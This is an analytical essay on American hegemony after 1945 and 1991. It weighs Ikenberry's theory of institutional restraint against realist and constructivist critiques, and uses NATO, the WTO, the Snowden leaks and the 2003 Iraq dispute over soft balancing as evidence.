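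Allies can also argue their case in Washington. The United States makes policy slowly and in public, with Congress, rival parties and the press involved, so its decisions are less likely to surprise them. Foreign governments and companies can lobby officials and legislators almost as domestic groups do. Ikenberry thinks this openness makes American power less alarming and harder to use against friends. His example is the Clinton administration's attempt, beginning in July 1993, to make Japan accept numerical targets for its imports. Japan largely held out despite threats of sanctions. The case shows that the United States could not simply dictate terms to a much weaker ally, but lobbying may not have been the reason, since Japan was also a rich country that Washington needed.

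Openness also has a drawback, which he says less about. Elections let allies see a change of policy coming, but they can also bring to power a president who wants to drop the restraint, and advance warning doesn't protect allies from that.

The last device is that leaving becomes harder over time. Institutions are hard to set up, people learn how to work within them, and other arrangements grow up around them. Ikenberry compares this to Microsoft's early advantage in software. Once enough programs ran on its system, customers stayed because switching was a nuisance, whatever they thought of the company. Similarly, a generation of officers, officials and exporters had built careers and businesses around the American order, and a rival order would have had to be far better to be worth the disruption.

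This explains well why small members stay. It explains the leader's behavior less well, and the leader's restraint is the part of the bargain most in doubt. Ikenberry himself observed in 2002 that the United States could walk away from agreements and "suffer fewer consequences than its partners".

The three settlements in *After Victory* give some idea of how well the devices work. Ikenberry expects the bargain to go furthest when the leader is far ahead and the states are democracies, whose promises he thinks are harder to break. In 1815 Britain favoured a general guarantee of security among the great powers, but it failed, mainly because states like Tsar Alexander's Russia could not bind themselves. In 1945 the American lead was larger and the main partners were democracies, and the settlement produced NATO, the Bretton Woods economic institutions and much else.

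The United States made real concessions after 1945. It gave up much of its plan for free trade because the British and other Europeans feared another depression and wanted more protection for their economies. But it also put pressure on Britain, making a 1946 loan conditional on the pound becoming convertible.

The settlement of 1919 fits the pattern less well. The United States was strong and its chief partners were democracies, yet the bargain fell through. Ikenberry blames President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and missed opportunities. Historians might well agree, but there are only three cases, and explaining one of them by an individual's failings leaves little evidence for the general pattern. Roland (2003), a historian who reviewed the book favourably, thought it did more to defend a theory than to rethink the history.

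### The settlement after the Cold War

The end of the Cold War gave the United States another chance to choose. The Soviet Union had collapsed, but the institutions that the Western allies had built to oppose it and to cooperate with each other were intact. In Ikenberry's account, American governments in the 1990s extended this Western order to countries outside it.

Germany was the first case. When the communist government in East Germany collapsed, diplomats considered a German federation outside NATO and a new security organisation for all of Europe, including the Soviet Union. Instead, the united Germany stayed in NATO and the European Community. This reassured neighbours who remembered the last united Germany. The German politician Karsten Voigt later explained that his country had wanted a structure that practically forced it to consider its neighbours' interests.

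Ikenberry also claims that the institutions reassured Moscow. In his account, Soviet leaders could accept a larger Germany in NATO because the Western countries had to agree among themselves before acting, and so seemed unlikely to exploit Soviet weakness. That may be part of the explanation, but Moscow also had little choice. Jack Matlock, an American ambassador to the Soviet Union whom Ikenberry quotes, thought that Mikhail Gorbachev cooperated because he could not reform his country while the Cold War went on. A leader in that position might have accepted the deal even if he didn't trust the West.

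NATO then took in new members from the former Soviet bloc. The Clinton administration hoped that membership, like new trade agreements, would help lock in democracy and market reforms. For the new members, the bargain worked much as Ikenberry describes: they accepted American leadership in return for a security guarantee and a say in the alliance's decisions. But expansion alarmed Russia, which remained outside, even as it reassured Poland. Waltz reported that many Russians thought NATO had broken promises, made in 1990 and 1991, not to admit former members of the Soviet alliance. Whatever Western leaders had promised, no institution gave Russia a vote on expansion. Restraint that protects members can leave outsiders more worried than before.

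The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, came closest to a formal limit on American power. It replaced a looser set of trade agreements with a permanent organisation and a procedure for settling disputes. Clyde Prestowitz, an American trade specialist whom Ikenberry quotes, complained in 1996 that Washington could no longer threaten Japan with sanctions to get a settlement, because Japan could have the WTO declare them illegal. Japanese officials, he wrote, were refusing even to meet American negotiators. This is among the best evidence for Ikenberry's view, because a weaker state used a rule to resist a stronger one, though Japan had been resisting import targets for more than a year before the WTO existed.

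Ikenberry also points to the number of America's alliance partners, which rose from 53 in 1991 to 55 in 2001 and 62 in 2003, while China had one throughout. The growth in the 1990s was small, and the figures count promises of defence, including one-sided ones. They show that many states wanted an American alliance, but not whether those states were attracted by the protection or by the limits on American power.

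It is also doubtful that American leaders in the 1990s were preparing for decline, as the two-period example requires. In 1992 Pentagon officials under Paul Wolfowitz drafted a plan to prevent any rival from emerging, partly by taking other advanced countries' interests into account and partly by keeping unmatched military strength. After the draft leaked and caused offence, a revised version dropped the language about preventing rivals but kept the aim of military superiority. These officials considered allies' interests as a way to prolong the American lead.

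Another motive may have been domestic. Derek Chollet and James Goldgeier, whom Ikenberry cites, argue that when the Clinton administration called America the "indispensable nation", it was talking mainly to Americans because it feared they would lose interest in the world. If so, institutions were useful to leaders who wanted to commit their successors, whether or not they expected the country to weaken.

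### Did the rules bind the United States?

Realists, who explain world politics chiefly by power, think this account reverses cause and effect. Mearsheimer, in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that institutions reflect the distribution of power and do little by themselves to keep the peace. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, called *After Victory* a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that organisations such as NATO and the WTO bind anyone. On this view, a strong state obeys rules when they suit it, and its allies obey because they need its protection.

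Waltz made the case in most detail, using NATO as his example. NATO had lasted longer than he forecast, but he thought it had largely faded away as a military alliance. In July 1990 its main European members announced large cuts in their forces without waiting for the common plan that NATO had promised. Liberals explained its survival by the staying power of institutions. Waltz granted that an organisation with 2,640 officials at headquarters has many people who want it to continue, but he argued that governments decide whether it does. In 1991 France and Germany were hoping to build a separate European defence organisation. An American official, Reginald Bartholomew, warned the European allies in a letter against taking independent positions, and France and Germany kept their plans within NATO. Waltz concluded that NATO's survival reveals "much about American power and influence and little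 about institutions".

The Bartholomew letter is awkward for Ikenberry because it shows the United States using an alliance to restrict its allies' choices when the alliance was supposed to be restricting American ones. He could reply that binding was always meant to work in both directions. That is true of the theory, but he would still need examples of NATO stopping the United States from doing something it badly wanted to do, and his account of the 1990s contains none.

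Waltz is less convincing on NATO enlargement. He attributed it to American domestic politics, including lobbying by arms manufacturers and Clinton's wish to win votes in cities with many people of East European descent. He also thought that the new members faced no military danger. Yet he noted that the Polish and Czech leaders, Lech Wałęsa and Václav Havel, were clamouring to join. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes their anxiety look more reasonable than he allowed. Their eagerness fits the general realist view that states join alliances for protection better than it fits his own explanation.

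Keohane and Martin (1995) begin the liberal reply by asking why major states spend so much on expanding institutions if institutions make no difference. Mearsheimer's answer was that American policymakers disliked realism and were blinded by ideology. That answer is awkward for a realist, because the United States was the most successful great power of the age. Ruggie, another political scientist who replied to Mearsheimer in 1995, added that American leaders after 1945 had definite institutional aims in creating the United Nations and NATO and in supporting European unity. They pursued these aims against opposition from realists at home, who would hardly have fought over something that made no difference.

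Waltz argued more simply that powerful states invest in institutions because they believe doing so serves their interests. Ikenberry would agree, since the leading state in his account accepts rules because it benefits from them. Keohane and Martin also say that institutions matter in combination with power. The remaining dispute is over whether the rules still bind the leader when its interests or its government change.

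Ikenberry later softened his position on that point. In *Liberal Leviathan*, he distinguished two versions of his earlier claim. In the strong version, the United States had tied itself so tightly to its institutions that it could no longer break free. In the weak version, a president could break free but wouldn't want to, and would suffer for doing so. The George W. Bush administration tried to do what the strong version had ruled out. The weak version is still defensible, but it makes restraint a matter of good judgement, which is much closer to what realists had said.

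### Telling the rules from the power behind them

Useful evidence has to come from cases where the rules and the protection would lead to different outcomes, such as a dispute that the leader loses. If the United States changes a policy because a WTO panel ruled against it, even though the change hurts its interests and no stronger power is threatening it, then the rule has had some effect. Trade disputes are a fairly easy test, however, because the sums are small compared with the value of the whole system. A war that Washington gave up because NATO allies objected would be much better evidence.

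Allies' private requests are another kind of evidence. A government that feared domination would ask for limits on American power, while one that feared abandonment would ask for more of it nearby. Ikenberry writes that after 1945 the Europeans came to worry more about abandonment, and he attributes this to American restraint, but the Soviet army may equally have been the cause. Either way, if a government mainly wanted American troops to stay, that is weak evidence that rules and a say in decisions kept it loyal. Records showing that allies gave up some protection for a larger say would be much stronger evidence.

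Comparing Europe and Asia gives a rough test of whether multilateral rules were the main thing holding the American order together. Japan and South Korea had only separate treaties with Washington, yet they drifted no further from the United States than NATO's members did after the Soviet Union collapsed. If multilateral rules mattered most, they should have drifted further. Instead, Japan and the United States agreed in April 1996 to expand their military cooperation. Ikenberry counts this as a success for binding, since a treaty between two countries also gives each some influence over the other. But the simpler reading is that Japan, which shared few institutions with the United States, stayed close because it wanted protection from China and North Korea.

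Western Europe provides evidence for the opposite view. Countries such as Belgium and Portugal had no threatening neighbour after 1991 and could have let the alliance lapse. They stayed, which is consistent with the institution having a value of its own. But they may also have stayed because membership cost little, especially for governments that were cutting their armies. The harder cases are those in which the leader dropped its restraint. Ikenberry (2019) later weighed his theory against two of them, the Iraq War and the Trump administration.

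## What does legitimacy add to a good bargain?

The bargain Ikenberry describes could work even if nobody thought it legitimate, because each side gets something it wants. Constructivists, who hold that shared beliefs shape what states want and do, doubt that interest alone could sustain it. *International Relations Theory and the Case Against Unilateralism* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) summarises the constructivist case before criticising it. On that view, if a leader lacks legitimacy, "every act of deference must be purchased or coerced", and its coalitions would last only as long as the payments and threats.

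A legitimate leader gets deference without bargaining for it, which is easy to overlook. Germany and Japan, for example, generally followed the American lead in the International Monetary Fund, though they could have done otherwise. American officials rarely thought about it, because a rule that gets in the way is more noticeable than a vote that goes smoothly. An invented example shows how much bargaining such habits might save. Suppose the leader needs 40 allies to go along with it on 25 matters a year, which makes 1,000 acts of deference. If 95 percent of them come without haggling, the leader has 50 bargains to strike. If only 80 percent do, it has 200, four times as many, even though the allies still defer most of the time.

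Some kinds of help are also hard to buy or force. Hurd points out that coercion works poorly for tasks that need enthusiasm or judgement, and that each use of it makes willing compliance less likely next time. A threatened ally may send troops, but it is hard to threaten an ally into promptly sharing everything its spies have learned.

When states defer to a leader with little pressure or persuasion, that doesn't prove they believe its leadership is legitimate. Whatever its members think of the leader, a long-standing alliance saves them from repeated haggling, much as a lease saves tenants from renegotiating their rent every day. Legitimacy adds something to the bargain only if it changes behaviour in ways that the bargain can't explain.

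### Three social limits on a unipole

In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Finnemore (2008) argues that a state with far more power than any other so often fails to get its way because it needs legitimacy to use that power effectively, and seeking legitimacy limits it in three ways.

A state can't confer legitimacy on itself. To win other states' approval, it has to let them judge its actions, which gives them some of its power. Before driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, for example, the United States asked the UN Security Council to authorise force. It was strong enough to act without a vote, but asking for one gave the Soviet Union and China a chance to refuse. Goodhart (2021) makes the related point that a leader can choose how to seek legitimacy but not how much it gets.

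Leaders often build institutions to gain legitimacy and then find them hard to control, because officials and judges may apply the rules against the state that wanted them. In 2002 the Bush administration put tariffs on imported steel. Judges at the WTO, which the United States had helped to found, ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and Bush lifted them the next month. That reversal is the kind of evidence that Ikenberry's account needs. But the European Union was about to impose retaliatory tariffs on more than $2 billion of American goods, so the ruling may have mattered mainly because it entitled others to retaliate.

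The remaining limit is hypocrisy, because a leader that justifies its position by appealing to principles will sometimes find them inconvenient. The United States pressed many countries to give up nuclear weapons, but it tacitly accepted Israel's and made a deal supporting civilian nuclear energy in India, which had built its weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finnemore thinks that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines a leader's legitimacy, but that a judicious amount helps the leader reconcile its ideals with its interests. She adds that principles can have lasting political effects even when the leader breaks them, citing American talk of democracy and human rights.

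Legro (2011), in *Sell Unipolarity?*, objects that little of this is unique to unipolarity. All states use shared norms to gain influence, and those norms can frustrate any of them. That is true, but Finnemore reasonably answers, in the book version of her article, *Legitimacy, hypocrisy, and the social structure of unipolarity* (2012), that a unipole faces few material limits, so social limits make up more of whatever restrains it.

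### What the Snowden leaks changed

Hypocrisy does a leader little harm if nobody is willing to point it out. In *The End of Hypocrisy*, Farrell and Finnemore (2013) explain why few governments had been willing. Allies benefited from the order the United States maintained, and feared that public criticism would push Washington into more selfish policies. Washington could also punish its critics, for instance by downgrading trade relations. Allies therefore complained in private. America's rivals China and Russia did complain publicly, but they were unconvincing as moral authorities.

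In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about American spying. Farrell and Finnemore thought little in them should have surprised experts, most of whom already assumed that the United States attacked Chinese computers and bugged European institutions. But the documents made it much harder for other governments to pretend they didn't know. As long as Washington could deny the spying, they could ignore it without looking foolish. Once the proof was public, every government knew all the others had seen it, and staying silent could make a government look weak.

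China's response illustrates this. American officials had planned a campaign to shame China over its hacking, beginning with threats and perhaps ending in indictments. Chinese officials knew that the Americans were hacking too, but had avoided saying so directly, to protect the relationship. After the leaks, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry publicly accused the United States of hypocrisy. Farrell and Finnemore wrote that Washington had been forced to abandon its campaign. They predicted a "hypocrisy collapse", after which the United States would have to bring its words and conduct closer together.

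The collapse was less complete than Farrell and Finnemore expected. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. The indictment relied on a distinction between stealing commercial secrets and spying on governments, which they had thought would probably be ignored. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets. No ally left NATO over the leaks.

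Their own explanation suggests why. If allies had overlooked American double standards because they benefited from the order and feared punishment, the leaks made overlooking them more embarrassing but removed neither reason for doing so. Polansky (2024), in *Hypocrisy Is Not a Real Problem in World Politics*, doubts that hypocrisy matters much. He begins with a comedian's joke whose point is that a terrible crime is worse than the criminal's hypocrisy. Similarly, a government that finds its phones tapped will object to the tapping, whether or not the Americans have ever praised privacy.

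Farrell and Finnemore could reply that principles reassure other states even when the leader sometimes breaks them. They argued that if the United States stopped claiming to serve the common good, other states would conclude that it had given up on the order it led, and would start defending their own narrow interests just as openly. This is plausible, but it makes principles valuable mainly as a signal of what the leader will do next, which a purely self-interested ally would also care about.

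### Obedience in exchange for order

David Lake's *Regional hierarchy* (2009) offers a rival account in which authority comes from an exchange. Lake defines authority as rightful rule, in which the leader has a right to command and the subordinate has a duty to obey. Scholars usually assume that such rights come from law. Lake's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, a film actor who became governor of California by winning an election held under the state's constitution. No law makes one country the governor of another, so most scholars conclude that no state has authority over any other.

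Lake replies that authority can also grow out of practice. One state provides order, by which he means protection from violence, secure property and some confidence that others will keep their promises. In return, other states comply with the demands it must make to provide that order, and regard those demands as legitimate. Such authority is usually partial. An ally might accept the leader's right to forbid it to join a rival alliance, but not the leader's right to order it into a war.

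In Lake's account, subordinates withdraw their recognition if the leader stops protecting them. Hurd expects legitimacy to be more durable. He accepts that it often begins in coercion or self-interest but thinks it can then develop a basis of its own.

Lake's theory implies that subordinate states will spend less on defence, trade more and join the leader's wars, and that the leader will aid them in crises. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, tested the implication about defence. He measured each country's security subordination to the United States between 1950 and 2000 with an index based on the number of American troops there relative to its population and how exclusively it relied on the United States as an ally. A second index measured economic subordination, using trade dependence and how closely a country's monetary policy followed America's. Countries that were more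 subordinate in security spent significantly less of their national income on defence, but economic subordination made no clear difference.

*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of teaching notes, repeats the test on Lake's data with a different statistical model and finds the same pattern. Its estimates imply that, other things being equal, a country scoring 0.1 higher on the security index spends about 14 percent less on defence relative to output, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 22 percent. The chapter also finds that subordinate countries start fewer military disputes. The predicted chance of starting one in a given year is as high as 8 percent at the bottom of the index and below 1 percent near the top, where there are few countries.

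These results are good evidence that protection changes what states do, but weaker evidence of authority. People who live beside a fire station may buy fewer extinguishers without believing that the fire brigade has a right to command them. Lake's security index counts troops and alliances, which measure how much protection a country gets rather than what its government thinks of American leadership. One of his explanations for the economic result is that economic subordination doesn't guarantee protection, which also suggests that protection explains the change in behavior.

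Low defence spending does suggest that these governments trusted the United States, at least if they could have afforded to spend more. A government that expected the Americans to abandon it or turn on it would have had reason to arm. But trusting a state to behave well is different from believing that it has a right to lead.

There is also some doubt about how voluntary the exchange is. *Embedded authority* (2017) cites an earlier book in which Lake wrote that voluntarily negotiated hierarchies might be almost too expensive for dominant states. For those cases, he ended up emphasising coercion by technologically superior powers.

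### Looking for belief

Opinion surveys are the most direct way to look for legitimacy, and repeating them can reveal sudden changes. But many ask whether people like the United States or trust its president, and someone can dislike a country and still think it entitled to lead. Surveys also usually ask the public, while governments make foreign policy. Surveying officials would avoid that problem, but Hurd warns that leaders misstate their motives, some to look like good international citizens and others to look hard-headed.

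UN votes provide a record of government behaviour going back to the 1940s. If a country's allies begin to vote against it more often, something has probably changed. But most General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so a government can vote against Washington and still welcome American bombers. Governments also vote together because they want the same things, and strong states can reward or punish other states for their votes. After Yemen voted against the resolution authorising force over Kuwait, the United States cut its aid.

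Actions that require sacrifice are harder to fake. Lake finds that subordinate states are more likely to enter a war once their leader has, often when they have no immediate interest in the conflict. But much of this support is symbolic. Nearly all the Latin American states followed the United States into the two world wars, but they contributed few or no resources. An ally may also make a small contribution so that the leader will defend it later. Hurd borrows another test of this kind from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who looked at whether other centres of power come to the aid of a threatened institution. For example, an army might declare its loyalty to the constitution during a crisis, though even then the soldiers may be protecting their pay.

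A government that breaks a rule often claims that the rule allowed what it did, or that the case was exceptional. Hurd thinks such excuses are worth studying even though many are insincere. An insincere excuse is weak evidence of what the government believes, but it does suggest that the government expects someone else to care about the rule.

The simplest measure, how often states comply, may be the least informative. Hurd asks what anyone could conclude from learning that states follow a rule 70 percent or 98 percent of the time without knowing why.

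### When obeying stops paying

A sceptic can explain all these signs of belief as politely expressed fear or self-interest. A weak government has good reasons to call a strong one's leadership rightful. Saying so is easy and pleases the leader, and it makes the weak government's obedience look like a choice to its own citizens. Brooks and Wohlforth add that few constructivists had worked out how a leading state gains or loses legitimacy, which makes their claims hard to test.

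Hurd replies that nobody can see fear or self-interest directly either, so there is no reason to make them the default explanation. He is right that every explanation needs evidence, but troops, aid and trade are easier to count than beliefs, which gives the sceptic an advantage in practice.

The obvious test of whether legitimacy adds anything is whether states keep complying when they no longer benefit from it. Hurd thinks this test, as usually put, is confused, because a state that believes in a rule has already let the rule shape its interests and so never sees itself as obeying against them. An outside observer can largely avoid this problem by counting only material gains and losses. Suppose a country votes with the United States while it receives $100 million a year in aid, and then the aid ends. If it changes its votes within a year or two, it was probably voting for the money. If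 it votes the same way for another ten years, with no new benefit and no threat, the money can't have been the main reason. A short delay would prove little, because governments are slow to change their policies and may hope the aid will return.

Compliance that the leader can't observe would also be good evidence. If an ally stopped a shipment that violated American sanctions, and Washington had no way of detecting it, fear of Washington would be a poor explanation. Researchers can't easily observe such cases either, at least until the archives open.

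Brooks and Wohlforth infer from constructivist theory that states which have begun to question an order might retaliate against its leader even if doing so badly hurt their immediate material interests. Neither fear nor short-term self-interest would explain such defiance. It would also be hard to explain with Lake's account if the leader were still providing protection and asking for no more than before, because the exchange he describes would still be worth keeping for those states.

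### Is the lead itself a matter of choice?

Most of these arguments start from an existing lead and try to explain why others accept it. Legro thinks this may reverse cause and effect. He argues that the number of great powers often results from what states choose and believe, so it can't be the main cause of their behaviour.

Legro's main evidence is that the United States behaved very differently each time it was far ahead. After the First World War it was the world's strongest country, but it cut its military spending, brought its troops home and refused to lead the world economy. After 1945 it had about half of the world's economic output and the only nuclear weapons, and it built alliances and institutions. In the 1990s it did little to remake those institutions. It adopted the expansive strategy that theorists expect of a unipole only after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Legro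 quotes Robert Jervis, who wrote that without terrorism "we might be talking about decaying or potential unipolarity".

This is good evidence that a lead doesn't determine how a state will use it. Good Authority's *Unipolarity is what states make of it* illustrates the same idea by comparing a world whose only superpower resembles Nazi Germany with one whose only superpower resembles modern Sweden. But the American cases are about hegemony, and they don't show that the lead itself was a choice. The United States would still have been the only great power in 1995 if it had not acted abroad.

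His other cases are more convincing. Germany became a pole in the 1930s largely because the Nazi government chose to rearm on a huge scale. When Legro was writing, China had over $2 trillion in cash, some of which it could have spent on rapidly expanding its nuclear forces and navy. The European Union could have become a rival to the United States fairly quickly if its members had agreed to act as one state. Legro thought both outcomes unlikely. Such choices are also open only to countries with enough resources, which rules out Portugal, for example. But where the resources exist, ideas help to determine whether a government turns them into military strength.

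The American military lead of the 1990s was likewise due in part to Germany and Japan choosing to stay lightly armed. If they did so partly because they trusted the United States, their acceptance of American leadership helped create the lead that, on Wohlforth's account, made resistance hopeless. A leader that lost that trust could therefore lose some of its relative power as well as its allies' cooperation.

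## Does acting without others' consent cost the leading state anything?

In the years after 2001 the United States kept its lead and went on protecting its allies, but paid less attention to their objections. The material and institutional explanations imply different outcomes under conditions close to these. Presidents since 1945 had generally treated unilateralism, acting without the consent of other states or shared institutions, as a last resort. Brooks and Wohlforth describe George W. Bush as working through institutions when that was easy and gathering a "coalition of the willing" when it wasn't.

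Most scholars who wrote about this, including many realists, expected that acting without others' consent would do the United States considerable harm. They thought other powers would combine against it, governments would cooperate with it less, or its leadership would lose legitimacy. Brooks and Wohlforth doubted all three claims. Both sides drew much of their evidence from the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

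### The dispute over Iraq

In September 2002 Bush asked the United Nations to act against Iraq for failing to disarm. Two months later the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which set up new weapons inspections and warned Iraq of "serious consequences" if it did not comply. The resolution did not explicitly authorise war. The United States agreed to return to the Council for further discussion before attacking, but maintained that it already had the permission it needed.

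T. V. Paul's *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005) recounts the failed attempt to get a second UN resolution before the invasion of Iraq. On 14 February 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his teams had found no weapons of mass destruction, though they could not account for many items. Ten days later the United States, Britain and Spain proposed the resolution, which declared that Iraq had missed its final chance. France, Germany and Russia announced on 5 March that they would block any resolution authorising force, and China took the same position the next day. The sponsors could not win even a majority, so they invaded without the resolution.

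Washington had also counted on Turkey, a NATO ally, because it wanted to attack Iraq from the north as well as from Kuwait. The Turkish government agreed to let about 62,000 American troops through. In return it expected about $6 billion in grants, further loans, and assurances about the future of Iraq's Kurds. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, with 19 abstentions, but the motion failed by three votes because the rules required a majority of everyone present.

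The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 had been much broader.

| | 1991 | 2003 invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council authorisation | Yes | No |
| American troops | About 540,000 | About 150,000 |
| Other countries' troops | More than 200,000 | About 47,000, nearly all British |
| Who paid the American costs | Other governments paid about $54 billion of $61 billion | The United States paid nearly everything |

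The table overstates what the leading state loses by acting without consent. In 1991 Iraq had conquered a neighbour, and about two-thirds of the foreign money came from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states, which were paying for their own defence. Germany and Japan make a better comparison because Iraq did not threaten them. Together they contributed about $16 billion, but even they might have refused to pay in 2003 for a war they thought unwise, even if the Security Council had approved it.

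### Opposition without armies

Some scholars saw opposition to the war as an early form of balancing. On Paul's account, second-rank powers such as France, Russia and China had not formed a military alliance because they did not expect the United States to conquer them, and several had nuclear weapons in case it tried. But they worried about its growing readiness to overthrow governments, so they turned to soft balancing, mainly through diplomacy and international institutions.

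Paul expects soft balancing under three conditions: the leader's behaviour is alarming but does not threaten the independence of the other major powers, the leader provides benefits they can't easily replace, and it would find it hard to retaliate. The other powers' main tool is the Security Council veto. A veto can't stop an American invasion, but it can deny the invasion legitimacy, which makes it harder to recruit foreign troops to keep the peace afterwards.

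Paul's other example is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which was meant to stop Serbian attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. Russia and China feared the campaign would set a precedent for intervention in Chechnya or Tibet. They kept the Security Council from authorising it, but their own resolution calling for a halt lost by twelve votes to three. Russia had more influence over how the war ended. Its envoy helped persuade the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms, and Russia secured a place for about 3,600 of its troops in the peacekeeping force.

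In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Pape (2005) thought the major powers were already in the early stages of balancing. He warned that if the Bush administration kept up its aggressive unilateral policies, soft balancing could prepare the way for arms races and military alliances. Stephen Walt, another realist, agreed that soft balancing might "lay the foundations for more significant shifts tomorrow". Walt believes that states respond to a leading state's apparent intentions as well as its power, so on his theory the leading state gains something by behaving well.

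But weak states used such methods long before 1991. Friedman and Long, in *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, describe how Latin American governments in the early twentieth century tried to end frequent American interventions by creating international norms against them. If weak states have long resisted strong ones in this way, the opposition of 2003 was not necessarily the start of anything larger.

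Christopher Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), adds a response that he calls leash-slipping, in which a state that does not fear an American attack still builds up enough military strength to run its own foreign policy. It wants to be able to manage without American help, partly because Washington would then have to take its wishes more seriously. Layne argues that successful leash-slipping would create new great powers and end unipolarity.

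His earliest case is Britain, which hoped between 1945 and 1948 to lead a "third force" of Western Europe and the British Empire, but failed because it was too weak. Clement Attlee, then prime minister, later said Britain had built an atomic bomb because it could not allow itself to be wholly in American hands. In the 1960s the French president, Charles de Gaulle, developed an independent nuclear force and tried to build a West European defence bloc around France and West Germany. President Kennedy worried that nuclear-armed Europeans might leave the United States "on the outside looking in", and his administration pressed West Germany into weakening its 1963 treaty with France.

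Both cases date from the period when Ikenberry thinks American restraint was winning Europe's consent. They suggest that an ally may want independence from even a considerate leader. Layne doubts that consulting allies prevents balancing, because they know the leader can stop consulting them whenever it likes. He thinks the invasion of Iraq was a mistake because it was unwise, and that it would have been just as unwise with everyone's approval. One reason for caution about his views is that he admits he was wrong to forecast in 1993 that unipolarity would soon end.

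### Was it balancing at all?

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, object that these writers treated almost anything that inconvenienced Washington as balancing. A government may oppose an American policy to make money, deal with a regional problem or win votes, or because it thinks the policy is mistaken. Brooks and Wohlforth count opposition as soft balancing only if the government was trying to protect itself from American power and would not have acted if the United States had been weaker. They also ask what the government was willing to give up, since it can make speeches in favour of a "multipolar" world without giving up anything.

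They apply this standard to the four cases other scholars cited most often. In their view, Russia helped Iran's nuclear programme for profit. Russia also sold weapons to China and India. These sales shifted some military power away from the United States, but Russia's aim was to save an arms industry that its own shrinking forces could no longer support. The friendship treaty that Russia and China signed in 2001 contained no promise of mutual defence, and both countries backed the American campaign in Afghanistan later that year.

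The third case is the European Union's attempt to build a joint military force. Brooks and Wohlforth attribute it to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, which had shown Europeans that they might have to handle nearby crises. European defence spending was falling at the time, which makes an attempt to match the United States unlikely. Layne counts the same force as leash-slipping. The two explanations are compatible because, as Erik Voeten points out in a comment published with the *Introduction* by Simms (2011), European forces built for other reasons would still make Europe less dependent on Washington and reduce American leverage.

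Iraq is the only case in which Brooks and Wohlforth think American unilateralism might plausibly have provoked soft balancing. Even there, they find other motives for each country:

- **Germany.** Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was behind in the polls in the summer of 2002 and needed to win back left-wing voters who opposed the war. He said that he would not support an invasion even if the Security Council approved it.
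- **Turkey.** The government supported the American request. Some members of parliament may not have known that abstentions would count against it, and leading generals soon wanted the decision reversed.
- **Russia.** Iraq owed Russia about $8 billion and had offered the Russian oil company Lukoil a contract worth about $12 billion. President Vladimir Putin joined the opposition only after France had promised to lead it, which kept the risk to his relations with Washington low.

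France is the hardest case for them, because President Jacques Chirac talked openly about a multipolar world and insisted on the authority of the Security Council. But France had also prepared to take part in the war, and its officers had talked to the American command about sending 15,000 troops. In January 2003 Chirac learned that the United States would invade Iraq regardless of what the inspectors found. He then quietly offered that France would express its disapproval but otherwise stand aside if Washington did not ask for a second resolution. Bush refused because Tony Blair, the British prime minister, needed the resolution for domestic reasons.

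Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that France was bargaining over a policy, since a government that saw American power as a threat would hardly have considered helping it expand in the Persian Gulf. The talks about troops are good evidence for this conclusion, but they also show that France was willing to offer real help if the Security Council kept control of the decision.

The disagreement is partly about how to define soft balancing. Paul's soft balancers do not fear an American attack, so a definition that requires states to be protecting their own security excludes much of what he describes. The motive still matters for predicting how opposition will develop. Schröder's election was over by the end of September 2002, whereas fear of American power would probably have lasted and spread. In the two years after the invasion, France and Germany hurried to repair their relations with Washington,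 which fits a quarrel about Iraq better than the beginning of a counter-alliance.

But a refusal hurts the leading state just as much whatever the motive. Voeten adds that the end of the Cold War had made refusals easier. In the early 1980s the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted new American missiles although most Germans wanted to postpone them, and Voeten thinks the Soviet threat helped him resist public opinion. Schröder faced no such threat. Some of the opposition Bush met may therefore have come from the loss of a common enemy, which better diplomacy could not have changed.

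### One reputation or many?

Liberal institutionalists worried more about cooperation than about alliances. They feared that if the United States ignored the Security Council when it wanted to go to war, other governments might doubt its promises on trade, disease and other issues. Lisa Martin, whom Brooks and Wohlforth quote, wrote that the American reputation for accepting limits had been largely destroyed and that international institutions could become "empty shells".

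This argument assumes that a state has a single reputation. George Downs and Michael Jones, whose work Brooks and Wohlforth rely on, argued that it has many, each tied to a particular agreement or kind of issue. A government that ignores the Security Council may still be a reliable member of the World Trade Organization, and its trading partners can see that.

Whether a state gains by breaking an agreement depends on how far the loss of trust spreads. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state gains 5 by breaking one of its 20 agreements and loses 1 in each agreement where its partners trust it less as a result. If it has a single reputation across all 20, it loses 20 and ends up 15 worse off. If trust falls only in the broken agreement and three similar ones, it loses 4 and ends up 1 better off.

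Downs and Jones noted that scholars had found almost no examples of a state losing its reputation in all other areas after breaking an agreement in one. The aftermath of the Iraq dispute looks similar. Russia kept working with the United States on intelligence, nuclear arms control, Afghanistan and North Korea while it opposed the invasion.

Even if a state has a separate reputation in each area, damage to one can matter, and Iraq damaged an important one. The United States and Britain had justified the invasion with intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. In August 2013, when Washington wanted to punish Syria for using chemical weapons, the British parliament voted 285 to 272 against joining in. The prime minister, David Cameron, had acknowledged in the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Britain had been America's closest partner in 2003, but in 2013 it withheld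 the same kind of help. The damage was confined to one area, as Downs and Jones would expect, but it lasted at least a decade.

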